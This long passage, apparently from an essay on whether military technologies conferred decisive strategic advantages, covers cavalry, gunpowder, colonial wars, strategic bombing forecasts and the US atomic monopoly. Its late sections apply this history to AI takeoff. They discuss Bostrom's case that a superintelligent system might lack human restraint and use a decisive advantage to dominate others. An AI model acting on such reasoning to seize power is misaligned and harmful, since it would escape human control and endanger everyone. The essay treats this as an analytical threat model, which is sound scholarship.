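plus a random error. *S* combines a society's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement on a scale where one unit means a tenfold increase. *A* is the harvest in tonnes per hectare, and *L* is the number of years since people began farming. *W* is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 for a society with one of them and 2 for a society with both.

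Suppose farmers harvest one tonne per hectare and have been farming for 5,000 years. Without iron or cavalry, *S* settles at about 4.8. If both arrive together, *S* rises by 0.32 in the first century, so the society roughly doubles in size. After four centuries it is more than eight times its original size, and it levels off at about 22 times because the squared term slows its growth. The coefficients are rounded, so these multiples are only rough, but the pattern of rapid growth followed by a plateau does not depend on their exact values.

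Bronze weapons began to spread around 3000 BC, and the first states larger than 100,000 square kilometres followed. In each major region of Eurasia, an empire of more than a million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry arrived. The largest empires then stayed at around three million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years. The great European colonial empires arose 300 to 400 years after effective guns appeared.

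The sizes of states therefore seem to have risen in steps, each after a new way of fighting appeared. But Persian, Indian and Chinese rulers founded most of the great empires centuries after other peoples first fought on horseback, and by then many of their rivals also had cavalry. A weapon that every state in a region has can't determine which of them wins, but it can make small states easier to conquer and so make the eventual winner larger.

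In Hawaii, new weapons came closer to making their holder suddenly dominant. The islands had several separate chiefdoms when Captain Cook's ships arrived in 1778. Soon afterwards Kamehameha, who ruled one of them, used Western weapons to unite the archipelago, but his rivals had also acquired some guns and foreign gunners.

### Problems with cause and coding

Turchin's method shows only that one thing regularly came before another. If a third factor, such as growing trade, brought horses first and large states later, the statistics could look the same. Turchin and colleagues reply that large states can't have produced cavalry, because people without states invented it.

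That is true of cavalry's origin but not always of its spread. The 2016 chronology dates the arrival of cavalry in southern China by the Han conquest, and in most of India by the expansion of the Mauryan empire. In those places the empire brought the cavalry. The 2021 study takes its cavalry dates from this chronology, so some of the apparent effect of horses on states may instead reflect states spreading cavalry. Measuring the supposed cause a century before its effect reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

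Horses also carry supplies and messages. Turchin and colleagues attribute the small size of the Aztec empire, less than 30,000 square kilometres, to the need to move everything on foot. The Incas had llamas and ruled far more land. If transport explains that difference, it may also explain part of the statistical effect attributed to mounted archers.

Other researchers have found a serious error in work based on the same databank. In 2019 some of Turchin's colleagues used Seshat to argue that people came to believe in moralising gods only after their societies had become large. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) showed that 61 per cent of the entries on such gods were missing, and that the 2019 team had counted them as evidence that nobody held the belief. The team retracted the article. A corrected version,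 *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that the main findings hardly changed.

This mistake concerned gods rather than weapons, and the 2021 study did not fill in missing military scores. But excavators who find no armour also have to decide whether a people had none or whether it rusted away. Other studies can't easily settle the question, because most of them also use Seshat. A review of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on it.

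Cavalry may not have appeared suddenly either. Anthony and colleagues, who argue that people were riding by about 3500 BC, acknowledge that they have to explain why evidence of riding on the steppe increases only around 1200 to 1000 BC. If they are right about the early date, people had been riding for over two thousand years before cavalry armies developed.

### Gunpowder and the tournament

Chinese alchemists had discovered gunpowder by the ninth century, and Chinese soldiers had guns by the 1280s. Europeans had guns by 1326. Early guns were slow, inaccurate and dangerous to their users, so armies used them alongside older weapons for generations.

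In *The Military Revolution* (1988), the historian Geoffrey Parker argued that changes in how Europeans fought helped them dominate other continents. After French cannon broke down Italian walls in 1494, Italian engineers developed low, thick fortresses with angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along every wall. Sieges became longer, armies grew, and governments had to find ways to pay for them. In the 1590s Dutch commanders taught ranks of musketeers to take turns firing and reloading. Shipbuilders put rows of heavy guns along the sides of ocean-going ships. By 1800 Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land.

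The economist Philip Hoffman explained in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) why Europeans kept improving. He treats war as a tournament between two rulers who compete for a prize worth *P*, such as a province or glory. Each has to pay a fixed cost *b* to have an army at all, and then chooses how many units of military effort to buy, *z*₁ or *z*₂. A unit costs the first ruler *c*₁ and the second ruler *c*₂, including the political trouble of raising taxes. The first ruler's chance of victory is his share of the total effort, so he expects to gain

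*Pz*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*

If each ruler chooses the best effort given the other's choice, their total effort is *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), and the first ruler wins with probability *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and having an army carries a fixed cost of 10. If each unit costs both rulers 1, they buy 50 units between them and each expects to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost, so war is worthwhile for both. If a unit costs the second ruler 3 instead, he has only a one in four chance of winning and expects to gain 6.25, which is less than the fixed cost. He gives up, and the stronger ruler takes the prize without fighting.

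In Hoffman's model, each unit of military effort is a chance to discover an improvement, and both sides have the best discovery by the next war. Similar rivals therefore keep fighting, spending and learning. A ruler without serious rivals, as China's emperor often was, learns less. Early guns were also of limited use against China's main enemies, who were horsemen from the steppe. In eighteenth-century India, wars were frequent, but rulers struggled to raise taxes to pay for them.

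Leads within Europe should therefore have been short, even as Europe as a whole moved ahead of regions that fought less or fought differently. Hoffman estimated that the firepower of French infantrymen grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1600 and 1750. At that rate, soldiers fifty years behind would have had about half the leaders' firepower.

### Did Europeans have an edge before the industrial age?

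The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that these improvements do not explain European expansion in Asia and Africa before the late eighteenth century. Europeans rarely took their new kind of army there. They came in small numbers, often as employees of trading companies, and relied on local allies, money and the permission of local rulers. They could occupy ports and sea routes, as Albuquerque had, partly because most of the great Asian empires cared more about land. When they challenged a major empire on land, they often lost. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in the 1680s and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

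The same events can support either side. In 1661 the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong, also called Koxinga, attacked the main Dutch fortress on Taiwan with about 25,000 men. A garrison of little more than a thousand held out for nine months before surrendering. Followers of Parker can cite the nine months as evidence of what a bastioned fortress could do, while Sharman can respond that the Dutch lost the island to an army that had good cannon of its own.

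The Ottomans took Crete from Venice in 1669 and besieged Vienna in 1683. Sharman takes their success as evidence that Europeans had no lead for most of the period. Hoffman thinks the Ottomans fell behind gradually because they found it harder to raise taxes and had to prepare for several kinds of war. His account is consistent with many Ottoman victories before the gap was large enough to matter.

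Hoffman and Sharman nearly agree about India. Both attribute much of the East India Company's success to its ability to raise money, and neither describes a weapon that only one side had. From the 1750s the Company conquered much of the country with drilled infantry and field guns, but most of its soldiers were Indian, and its opponents bought the same weapons and hired European officers. In 1780 the army of Mysore destroyed a British force at Pollilur.

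Sharman seems right that Europeans did not dominate Asia or Africa on land before about 1750. The 35 per cent figure doesn't contradict him, because much of that land was in the Americas and Siberia. Parker's argument is strongest for ships and fortresses, which let small garrisons survive among much larger states.

### Steam, rifles and the limits of imported weapons

In the nineteenth century, factories gave Europeans a much larger advantage, though it did not always bring victory. The figures below are approximate, particularly for the defenders, because those counts often came from their enemies.

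| Conflict | Invading force | Defending force | Invaders' losses | Defenders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Opium War, 1839–1842 | 19,000 from Britain and India, including sailors | 200,000 Chinese, widely scattered | 69 killed in battle, many more by disease | Perhaps 20,000 killed or wounded |
| Isandlwana, January 1879 | 1,800 British and African | 20,000 Zulu | 1,300 killed | At least 1,000 killed |
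| Adwa, March 1896 | 17,700 in Italian service | 100,000 Ethiopian | 6,000 to 7,000 killed | 4,000 to 7,000 killed |
| Omdurman, September 1898 | 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese | 52,000 Sudanese | 48 killed | About 11,000 killed |

In China the British benefited most from steam. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that needed only a few feet of water, attacked forts and war junks near Canton in 1841. Sailing ships depended on the wind, but steamers could tow them up the Yangtze. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the canal that carried grain to Beijing, and the emperor's government soon accepted their terms. Britain gained Hong Kong, trading rights and a large payment, though it did not rule China.

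At Isandlwana the British had modern breech-loading rifles, while most Zulus fought with spears and some with old muskets. The British were outnumbered about 11 to 1, so by Lanchester's square law each soldier had to be about 120 times as effective as a Zulu to fight on equal terms. They stood in a long, thin line far from their camp, and the Zulus went round its ends and defeated them. Six months later, at Ulundi, the British formed a closed square, added machine guns and won, losing about a dozen men. They carried the same rifles in both battles, so much of the difference must have come from how they fought.

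Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, had spent years obtaining rifles from France, Russia and Italy itself, and he also had modern artillery. The Italians advanced through the mountains at night in separate columns that lost touch with one another, and his army defeated them one at a time. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence. Menelik also had more soldiers than the Italians and a state that could gather and feed them, but without the rifles they might have been defeated as heavily as the Sudanese were at Omdurman.

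The Sudanese also had foreign weapons, mostly captured. In 1883 they had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under a British officer and taken its rifles and guns. By 1898 many of these were worn out and good ammunition was scarce, while the invaders had built a railway through the desert to keep themselves supplied. The Sudanese commanders also sent their men across open ground in daylight against artillery, machine guns and gunboats.

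A ruler could buy rifles much more easily than he could build the factories to make them. Blacksmiths working for the West African leader Samori Ture copied French repeating rifles by hand but could not make enough for his army. European governments also helped prolong their lead by agreeing at Brussels in 1890 to restrict sales of modern firearms in most of Africa.

### Why some innovations spread quickly

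In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz assesses innovations by how much each unit costs and how far an army or navy has to reorganise to use them. Expensive weapons that fit existing organisations tend to favour countries that are already rich. Innovations that require major reorganisation spread slowly and can favour newcomers, who have fewer habits to give up.

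His cases include two kinds of warship. HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the British fleet in December 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten of the heaviest guns instead of four. It was costly, but admirals could use it much as they had used its predecessors. Germany had its first equivalent in October 1909. Aircraft carriers were also costly, and needed new crews, new tactics and officers willing to replace the battleship. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies were better at using carriers by the 1940s. Most other navies never built an effective carrier force.

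Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have also become harder to copy because they are more complex. Before the First World War, German shipyards could build dreadnoughts with skills they already used for other ships. A modern fighter aircraft needs special engines, materials and software that civilian factories can't supply. The American F-4 of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 has millions. Stolen plans provide limited help because engineers learn much of what they need by solving problems themselves.

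The Gillis' main example was China's J-20, a stealth fighter that entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and at first had inferior engines. China has since built hundreds of J-20s, so complexity delayed it but did not stop it. The comparison also assumes that the rival wants the same machine, but a country that can't build a stealth fighter may still find a cheaper way to shoot one down.

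Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) goes further in questioning the value of the best weapons. By 1918, he argues, firepower was so deadly that troops could survive only by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups and combining different weapons. He calls these methods the "modern system" and argues that new technology is mainly effective against armies that have not mastered them. In July 1944 British forces in Normandy attacked with over a thousand tanks and control of the air, but deep German defences stopped them within three days. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost only a few hundred soldiers. Biddle attributes this to the combination of advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions, and thinks neither would have been enough alone.

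The German victory over France in 1940 supports his argument. France and Britain had at least as many tanks as Germany, and some of theirs had thicker armour. The Germans concentrated their tanks in armoured divisions, gave them radios and let junior commanders exploit gaps. They defeated France in six weeks, and their enemies needed several years to match their organisation.

### Lead times

The length of a lead depends on which rival we measure it against. The table shows how long it took a named rival to get a comparable weapon. Learning to use the weapon well sometimes took longer.

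| Innovation | First holder | Lead time | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalry | Steppe peoples, about 1000 BC | About 1 century over Assyria, 6 over northern China and 13 over Japan | Neighbours learned to ride in battle |
| Guns | China, by the 1280s | About 40 years over Europe | Knowledge spread across Eurasia |
| Breech-loading infantry rifle | Prussia, 1841 | 25 years over France | France adopted a better rifle in 1866 |
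| Iron steam warship | Britain, in China from 1841 | 27 years until a Chinese arsenal launched a steam warship | China hired foreign engineers and built arsenals |
| Tank | Britain, September 1916 | 7 months over France, 18 over Germany | Both already had the necessary industry |
| Dreadnought | Britain, 1906 | Nearly 3 years over Germany | German shipyards built their own |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | 34 years over China | China developed the J-20 |

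Leads over industrial rivals were mostly short, but a rival may also choose not to copy a weapon, as Austria did with the Prussian rifle. Austria fought beside Prussia in 1864 and saw the rifle in use, but its commanders preferred bayonet charges and feared that soldiers would waste ammunition. Two years later Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks. Prussian infantrymen could lie down and fire several times as fast as the Austrians, who had to stand up to reload. In 1870 the French had a rifle with about twice the range of the Prussian one, but they lost to a Prussian-led army with better artillery and a better general staff.

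None of these innovations clearly passes the suddenness test. Early guns, tanks and cavalry worked poorly. Steamships had carried passengers for more than thirty years before the *Nemesis* reached China, and AI Impacts found that breech-loading rifles did not raise the record for firing rate.

On the other three tests, the wars in China and Sudan come closest to fitting the cheat-code claim. Britain's opponents could not copy its weapons in time, and much of its success came from those weapons and the industry and transport behind them. Sudan passes the dominance test, but China passes only in part, because Britain dictated a treaty without conquering the country. Adwa fails on dominance and exclusivity. Prussia passes against Austria on exclusivity and partly on attribution, but its victory gave it leadership of Germany, not mastery of its other rivals. Cavalry passes on dominance in many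 places, but its users seldom kept it exclusive for the centuries they needed to build an empire.

Britain was the only country with dreadnoughts for almost three years, but it did not gain dominance from them. It was at peace with every other naval power during that time, and the new ship had made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships less valuable.

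## Weapons expected to be decisive: strategic bombing and the atomic monopoly

Between the world wars, many people believed the bomber could win a war within weeks, and after 1945 some believed the same of the atomic bomb. Few admirals had expected this of the dreadnought, though they valued it highly. Officials and officers wrote down how much damage they expected bombers and atomic bombs to do, so we can compare their forecasts with what happened.

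### "The bomber will always get through"

Physicist Patrick Blackett's *Studies of War* (1962) reports that experts were predicting as early as 1912, nine years after the Wright brothers first flew, that air attacks would devastate cities. By the 1930s, many people in Britain feared a "knock-out blow". Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008) describes the usual version, in which a huge fleet of bombers would attack London and other cities at the start of the next war with explosives, fire bombs and poison gas. The attack would kill or injure hundreds of thousands of people within days and force the government to surrender within weeks. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, who had already been prime minister twice, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through".

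Officials who had to order hospital beds and coffins needed numbers. In *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), part of Britain's official history of the war, Richard Titmuss traced how they got them. They multiplied three estimates:

casualties = tons of bombs per day × days of bombing × casualties per ton

The casualty rate came from the First World War, when about 300 tons of German bombs killed or injured 4,820 people in Britain, or 16 per ton. In London the rate was 52 per ton in sixteen night raids and 121 in two daytime raids. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton, a third of them deaths. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from, but they kept using it. Later the Home Office raised it to 72, because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War.

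The expected weight of bombs also grew, from 75 tons a day in 1922 to 700 in 1939. In 1937 a committee considering compensation for victims assumed that 600,000 people would die and 1.2 million would be injured in sixty days, which is the toll of 600 tons a day at 50 casualties per ton. Titmuss also describes a group of psychiatrists who thought mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

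### What the bombs did

The table compares the forecasts with the outcomes that Titmuss reports.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Bombs on London** | About 9,800 tons in the first fortnight | Less than 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| **Casualties per ton in large cities** | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| **Deaths in Britain** | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
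| **Houses destroyed** | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |
| **Houses damaged** | 1 to 2 million in the first year | About 3.5 million in the whole war |

Erdil told Patel that Britain had fewer casualties from bombing in six years than its government had expected in the first three weeks. Titmuss's figures confirm this. At the expected 700 tons a day and 50 casualties per ton, a fortnight of raids on London would have killed or injured 490,000 people. German bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed or injured about 295,000 people in Britain during the whole war.

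Erdil also put the error at about two orders of magnitude. That is right for the average rate, since the 1937 forecast works out to 30,000 casualties a day and the actual average was 146. But it overstates the error for the worst months of 1940, when casualties were several times the average.

The forecasters overestimated what the German air force could do and underestimated the defences. British fighters, guided by radar, shot down so many bombers in daylight that the Germans switched mainly to night raids in September 1940. German crews had trouble finding their targets in the dark, as British crews did over Germany. In 1941 an official study of the British crews' photographs found that only about one in three of the aircraft credited with attacking a target had come within five miles of it.

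People on the ground also adapted. Many left the city centres, and Titmuss found that moving even a few miles out made them much safer. Others slept in shelters. Firefighters and volunteers put out fires before they spread, and local and central authorities carried out more than ten million repairs to damaged houses.

Baldwin was right that most bombers would get through, but an air force had to send them again and again. If 5 per cent of bombers fail to return from each raid, a crew that has to fly thirty raids has only a 21 per cent chance of finishing. The losses made bombing very expensive. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, Britain put 40 to 50 per cent of its war production into its air forces, and the United States 35 per cent. Erdil said the Allies spent four or five dollars for every dollar of German property they destroyed. He gave no source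 for the ratio, and it leaves out the fighters and guns that Germany had to keep at home.

Officials had, however, underestimated how many houses each ton of bombs would damage. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily. The government had prepared for mass death and panic and did not expect so many homeless people.

### Tokyo, and what forecasts are good for

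Patel objected that bombing eventually became as destructive as people had feared. In one night in March 1945, American bombers killed about 84,000 people in Tokyo. He added that planners later struggled to find Japanese cities still intact enough to be worth an atomic bomb. Erdil replied that this level of destruction took years to reach, while the British had expected it within weeks.

The Tokyo raid supports Patel's point better than he claimed. The Americans dropped about 1,700 tons of bombs that night, and around 125,000 people were killed or injured, according to official counts. That is roughly 75 casualties per ton, slightly more than the Home Office's figure of 72. But the bombers carried mostly fire bombs, the houses were wooden and packed together, and Japan had few fighters that could intercept at night.

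Even then Japan did not surrender for another five months, although American aircraft burned dozens more of its cities. Germany fought on until Allied armies had occupied most of it. The historian Richard Overy, in *The Bombers and the Bombed*, estimates that bombing killed about 600,000 civilians in Europe during the whole war, the number the British committee had expected in Britain alone in sixty days. The theory of the knock-out blow predicted both destruction and surrender, and it was wrong about surrender even where the destruction came close to what it predicted.

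Bombing did weaken Germany's armed forces, but bombers were most effective when combined with other forces. After American bombers began attacking synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, the German air force had to cut its use of aviation fuel by almost a third within two months. By then, fighters could escort the bombers all the way to their targets, and Allied armies were ready to exploit the shortage.

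Erdil and Besiroglu used the British forecasts to argue against detailed plans for advanced AI. They expect people to learn so much along the way that today's plans will be obsolete, and would prefer better institutions that can adapt. The case supports their distrust of forecasts, because officials repeated a multiplier based on eighteen raids until it seemed like a fact. It is weaker evidence against planning, because Titmuss thinks the government's protective measures may explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome. Plans based on the wrong numbers may therefore still have saved lives.

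The exaggerated forecasts also affected diplomacy. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. Germany therefore gained some influence from a weapon that could not yet cause the damage people feared.

### The American stockpile

With the atomic bomb, one aircraft could destroy most of a city, so bombers no longer had to return night after night. The bomb's explosive power by weight was thousands of years ahead of the trend. But the United States had very few of these bombs. The table gives the official American counts from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and higher counts from political scientist Scott Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Soviet estimates come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

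| Year | American bombs, official count | American bombs, Gartner | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

These numbers overstate how many bombs the United States could have used at short notice. In early 1947 it probably had parts for about seven, and none was assembled. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to put one together. Until 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed bases in places such as Britain or Okinawa to reach Soviet cities. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned. Factories began making the first mass-produced bomb only in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

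Hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written much of the law on atomic energy, asked whether it had five, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as complaining that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

### What an attack would have achieved

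In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked for an assessment of the military's plan to attack seventy Soviet cities in about thirty days. Six officers led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon replied the following May in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, and that oil refineries would be damaged most.

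But the officers did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose control, and they thought most Soviet people would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although it would later run short of fuel. The officers still recommended using atomic bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

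All these estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target. Harmon's committee had instructions to leave the chances of delivering the bombs to a separate study. The plan called for 133 bombs, more than two and a half times the official count for 1948.

Even a perfect attack would have done less harm than the Soviet Union had recently survived. It lost about 27 million people in the war with Germany, ten times Harmon's highest estimate of deaths. Its steel production fell by more than half between 1940 and 1942, but its army still reached Berlin. The comparison isn't exact, because the United States had supplied the Soviet Union with trucks, food and fuel during that war, and would have been its enemy in an atomic war.

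Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the monopoly and other possible decisive advantages, disagreed over whether the United States could have dominated the world. One thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a huge part of its territory and industry, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second reader's view fits the stockpile figures better, since the United States still had only nine bombs in 1946.

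### Proposals for using the monopoly

Some people nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In the chapter *Decisive Strategic Advantage* of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have tried to make the monopoly permanent. It could have built as many bombs as possible and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have offered to give up its bombs in exchange for a world authority strong enough to stop anyone else from making them.

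The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann supported launching or threatening a first strike. Russell mainly wanted a threat that would make Stalin accept international control. After the monopoly ended, Major General Orvil Anderson told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week", and the air force suspended him from his command.

The American government tried a version of the peaceful course in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium mining and all dangerous nuclear work, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Stalin rejected the plan. Bostrom explains that the Soviet Union and its allies could expect to be outvoted in both the Security Council and the General Assembly.

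The order of the steps was another obstacle. The United States would have kept its bombs until the agency was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme. Soviet diplomats proposed that the Americans destroy their bombs first, so each government was asking the other to trust it during the most dangerous stage.

### Why the monopoly did not become domination

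The shortage of bombs probably best explains why the United States did not exploit its atomic advantage in the years up to 1947, but it explains less about later years. In 1950 the United States had about 299 bombs and the Soviet Union about five, but the Americans did not attack the Soviet Union or use atomic bombs in Korea, even when Chinese troops were driving the American army back.

Soviet forces in Europe help explain this restraint. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million in 1947. Western governments believed the Soviet army had 175 divisions, although many were far below full strength. If Harmon's committee was right, the United States could have destroyed seventy cities and still lost Western Europe, at least for a while.

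Poor intelligence made an attack both less promising and less urgent. American planners relied heavily on old maps and captured German photographs to find targets. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence officials thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953. A president who expected the monopoly to last four more years would have had little reason to start a terrible war right away.

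Moral and political restraint mattered too. President Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands. In July 1948 he told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Bostrom emphasises that conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable moral, economic, political and human harm. We cannot tell what Truman would have done with a thousand bombs in 1947. But restraint and military weakness probably reinforced each other, because a leader who already finds an attack repugnant is unlikely to order one that might fail.

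The monopoly may still have given the United States some influence. It did not prevent Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, but fear of the bomb may have made him cautious. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, and Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

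The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Igor Kurchatov had been leading a small research programme since 1943, and Stalin gave it the highest priority two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima. Soviet physicists started their first reactor in December 1946 and a larger one, which made plutonium for the bomb, in June 1948.

The Soviets had help from spies, notably Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The Soviets also had the American government's published account of the Manhattan Project, which described the main methods without revealing how to build the bomb. The project's success had already been enough to show them that a bomb was possible.

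In 1951 a committee of the US Congress concluded that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building the atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates that they saved one to two years. By his estimate, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without espionage. Soviet physicists were also working on their own design, which they tested in 1951. It weighed about half as much as the bomb they had copied from the American design and was nearly twice as powerful.

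British physicists had helped design the American bombs, so Britain, unlike the Soviet Union, did not have to steal the plans. It still took more than five years to get from the decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to a test in October 1952. Even with the design, a country needed time to assemble uranium, reactors and skilled workers. The Soviet government spent far more on these than Britain did, and its troops had seized more than a hundred tons of uranium compounds in Germany, which Kurchatov thought had saved about a year.

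A two-year delay could still have mattered. By the official count, the United States had 438 bombs in 1951, so espionage may have ended the monopoly just as the stockpile was becoming large enough to be much more useful.

### Bostrom's lead times

Bostrom compared the atomic monopoly with leads in five other American and Soviet races.

| Technology | First | Second | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
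| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

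The median lead is 20 months, but the figures depend on what counts as the same achievement. In 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The 36-month lead is measured to the first Soviet two-stage bomb, in 1955. Bostrom dates the missiles later than their 1957 test flights, presumably because he counted when they entered service.

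Technological leads once lasted much longer. China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years, and Europeans did not master porcelain until the eighteenth century. Neither monopoly made China dominant over its customers. Some recent leads were unknown to outsiders. British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

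Bostrom concluded that strategic projects typically lead by a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast AI takeoff would last and shorter than a slow one. He also argued that a lead can be decisive even if a rival's takeoff has already begun. In his example, an AI project takes nine months to go from human level to the point where the system drives most of its own improvement. It then grows fastest over the next three months, becoming far more capable than any human. A rival six months behind would begin that three-month period in month 15, three months after the leader had finished it.

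During the atomic monopoly, the American stockpile grew quickly, but building each bomb did not make the next one easier to invent. The leader in Bostrom's example, by contrast, gets rapidly better at improving itself. Bostrom's argument depends on whether AI progress works this way.

### Would an AI hold back?

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might use the kind of advantage that the United States left unused. He begins with attitudes to risk. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and few governments would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold.

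Suppose that a war would either double what a country controls or leave it with nothing. A leader who values every unit equally should attack if the chance of victory is above 50 per cent. But if the leader values the country's holdings in proportion to their square root, victory multiplies that value by only 1.41, and the chance must be above 71 per cent. An AI system need not value each additional unit less than the last, so it might accept a gamble that Truman would have refused. It also need not follow moral rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits.

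Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If 60 people in a group of 100 seize power, 35 of them could later exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could then exclude the other 15. Each member therefore has some reason to respect the existing rules. A single system with unified goals would not have this problem, and it might also predict more accurately what would happen after it took over.

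Finally, a large enough advantage would make domination easier and less destructive. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily, neither of which the United States could do in 1949.

His argument shows that an AI system could lack human restraints, but not that it would. A developer might give it strong prohibitions or make it cautious about irreversible acts. A system made up of many agents with different goals could also have its own coordination problems. The historical case supports the narrower conclusion that we should not expect every holder of a decisive weapon to behave as the United States did, because American restraint depended partly on costs and attitudes that another holder might not share.

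### Old missiles against new weapons

As Erdil pointed out, Russia's old missiles might still deter a much more advanced attacker. A fifty-year-old nuclear warhead still destroys a city if it gets through, whereas conventional forces become less useful as their rivals advance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a technological lead can be decisive. He attributes the coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991, after a 100-hour ground war, to a lead of 20 to 30 years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is poor evidence of what the same lead could do against a country that had them.

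A simple calculation shows why deterrence is hard to overcome. Suppose that a country has *N* warheads. Each has a probability *s* of surviving a surprise attack and, if it survives, a probability *d* of getting past the attacker's defences. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one reaches a city is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *sd*)ᴺ

If an attacker destroys 99 per cent of an enemy's 1,500 warheads on the ground and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest, it still has a 78 per cent chance of losing at least one city. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the attacker must cut each warhead's chance of getting through to about one in 150,000. Stopping nineteen in twenty nuclear weapons would therefore not be nearly enough, whereas defenders in the Second World War could make bombing unsustainable by shooting down one aircraft in twenty.

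The warheads may not be independent, though, because an attacker who disabled the communications that carry launch orders could stop most of them at once. Better sensors could also find missile submarines, which survive mainly by staying hidden. Such an advance would be close to Bostrom's button. The attacker would also have to trust it without being able to test it fully before the war.

The Soviet Union had no such protection for most of the monopoly. Even in 1950, its five or so bombs were no great threat to American cities, because its bombers could not reach most of them and return. Its army in Europe was the stronger deterrent. A country can therefore limit what a rival gains from a technological lead without copying the technology, as long as it can threaten something the rival values.

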